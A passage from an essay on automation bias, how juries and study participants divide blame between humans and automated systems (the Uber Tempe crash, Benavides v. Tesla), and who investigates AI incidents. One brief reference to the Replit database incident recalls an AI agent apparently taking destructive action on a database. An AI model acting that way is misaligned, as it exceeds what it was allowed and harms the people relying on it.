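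Experiments partly support the claim about attention. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed the aid's bad advice less often than the others.

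In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation in a small sample, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation. But the study suggests that threatening trained professionals with blame adds little to the responsibility they already feel.

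Holding overseers accountable probably helps when they are able to catch the error but might otherwise not bother. It cannot help the remote pilot of a boat whose cameras are off. A named overseer also doesn't have to be the only one held responsible, since a company can be responsible for the design and staffing while the overseer is responsible for following the rules.

### How people divide blame

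Whether the blame is shared in practice depends partly on how ordinary people judge such cases, because some of them sit on juries. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied these judgments in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control, one driving and the other able to step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

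Awad and colleagues warned that juries might be too lenient towards the makers of faulty cars, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead of standards set by verdicts.

In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues addressed awareness more directly. Their participants recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash but still put most of the blame on the driver, as Elish's theory would predict. This suggests that explaining human limitations to a jury may not be enough to shift the blame.

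*Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) points the opposite way. It compared automated cars with human drivers making the same mistake. People blamed both less when the situation was difficult, but they blamed the automated car more than the human throughout. These findings would be compatible with the earlier ones if people blame a machine less when a person was there who should have stepped in. The presence of an overseer would then protect the maker's reputation.

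All three studies used short descriptions of imaginary crashes. Participants in Awad's experiments were also told who had made a mistake, which the two sides at a trial usually dispute.

### The operator in Tempe

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over the death in Tempe. The following year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

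The original charge required criminal negligence, which under Arizona law means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the failure is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do. Endangerment requires recklessness, which means being aware of such a risk and consciously disregarding it. The operator therefore admitted to more awareness of the risk than the original charge required. Endangerment was the lesser offence because the prosecution did not have to prove that she caused the death.

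The Uber safety driver in effect admitted that she knew it was dangerous to look away from the road, but not that she had seen the pedestrian in time. Uber's rules and her training are good evidence that she knew the general risk.

The plea also left a factual dispute unresolved. Her lawyers maintained that the television show was playing on her personal phone while she looked at work messages on a company phone, which was not what she had told the NTSB. A trial might have tested their account. A guilty plea is weak evidence of what happened, because a defendant may accept probation to avoid the risk of prison.

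Uber contributed considerably to the crash. According to the NTSB, the company had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and its managers rarely watched the videos of operators, which would have shown who was using a phone. Uber settled with members of the pedestrian's family within two weeks of the crash, but only the operator was convicted.

The Uber case fits Elish's description of a crumple zone only in part. It was fair to hold the operator responsible for something, because she had a working brake and steering wheel, she had broken clear rules, and paying attention would probably have made a difference. The description does fit in that little criminal responsibility went to anyone else, even though Uber had switched off the car's standard emergency braking and left one person to make up for it.

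The case is also a problem for the argument that naming an overseer makes a system safer. The operator was the named person, knew the rules, and was alone in the car with nobody to share the blame, yet she still took her eyes off the road. A manager who had watched a few of the videos might have done more to keep her attention there.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

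Unlike in Tempe, hardly anyone disputed what the driver had been doing. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports that even the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged McGee's negligence. He argued that Tesla was also at fault because it let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did not switch it off as soon as a driver showed signs of distraction. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

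McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much, and had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. If that is true, he had lost track of the road (level 1) and was wrong about what the car would do (level 3). Tesla could have contributed to the second error through its design and marketing, but not to his dropping the phone. He testified years after the crash, and it suited him to share the blame, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs and so had less to gain than a defendant would.

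In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to CBT News, Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, nearly six times its share of the compensation.

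Consistent with Awad's results, the jury assigned more responsibility to the human when both human and machine had erred. One verdict cannot confirm those results, and a careful jury could have assigned McGee 67% because he was speeding towards a stop sign with his head down. The punitive damages give little reason to think the jury was lenient towards the manufacturer.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) announced a brief from business groups, which argue that the verdict would create a duty to fit cars with features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The first objection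 is serious if a court is asking what a reasonable manufacturer would have done in 2019, but it is less persuasive as a reason to leave the whole burden with drivers, whose lapses of attention manufacturers can predict.

The case also shows how much a finding of responsibility can depend on who holds the evidence. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but the plaintiffs' expert then recovered it from the car's computer. An overseer accused of inattention is often in the same position as the plaintiffs, because the logs that might explain the mistake belong to the employer or the vendor.

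Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, the manufacturer of a defective product will owe the victim full compensation even if a third party, such as a careless driver or overseer, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that person afterwards. Courts will still have to decide whether the product was defective, but they will not need to assign the overseer a percentage of the fault before the victim can be paid.

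### Who would investigate an AI incident

A court considers only the cases that somebody brings, and each side presents the evidence that helps it. Learning from the remaining cases and evidence requires a body that can collect logs and question overseers to help prevent further incidents.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving cars to reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives while an approved self-driving feature is in control. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

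Proposals for AI in general have focused on reporting and on what investigators would need. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They discuss, among other choices, whether reports should go to a regulator or to an agency with no regulatory powers, and whether those who report should be anonymous. Those two choices matter most for evidence about awareness, because an overseer has less reason to withhold information from an agency that cannot punish anyone.

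*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. These records would have helped considerably in investigating the Replit database incident. But the "cognitive" causes in the paper's framework are failures by the agent, such as misunderstanding a request. To assess the person in charge, investigators would also need a record of what the software showed that person and when.

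The EU's 2026 amendments make the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of AI within the largest online platforms and, with some exceptions, of providers that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it. Those providers will report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the Office. Its officials can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, bring in independent experts, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers.

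These are strong powers for finding out what happened, and the order to preserve data could make up for the six-month limit on logs. But the AI Office can also fine the companies it investigates. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists both early detection of risks and accountability as aims of incident reporting, whereas Annex 13 separates prevention from liability. The amendments restrict the use of what the AI Office collects to the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include enforcing the Act with fines.

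An employee who tells an inspector "I stopped reading the requests after the first hour" may therefore be giving evidence against their own employer. The company would pay the fine, but the employee could still lose their job. The EU could reduce this problem without weakening enforcement by letting a separate body take overseers' statements and barring the AI Office from using those statements to set a penalty. The AI Office could still use the logs, designs and staffing records to set one.
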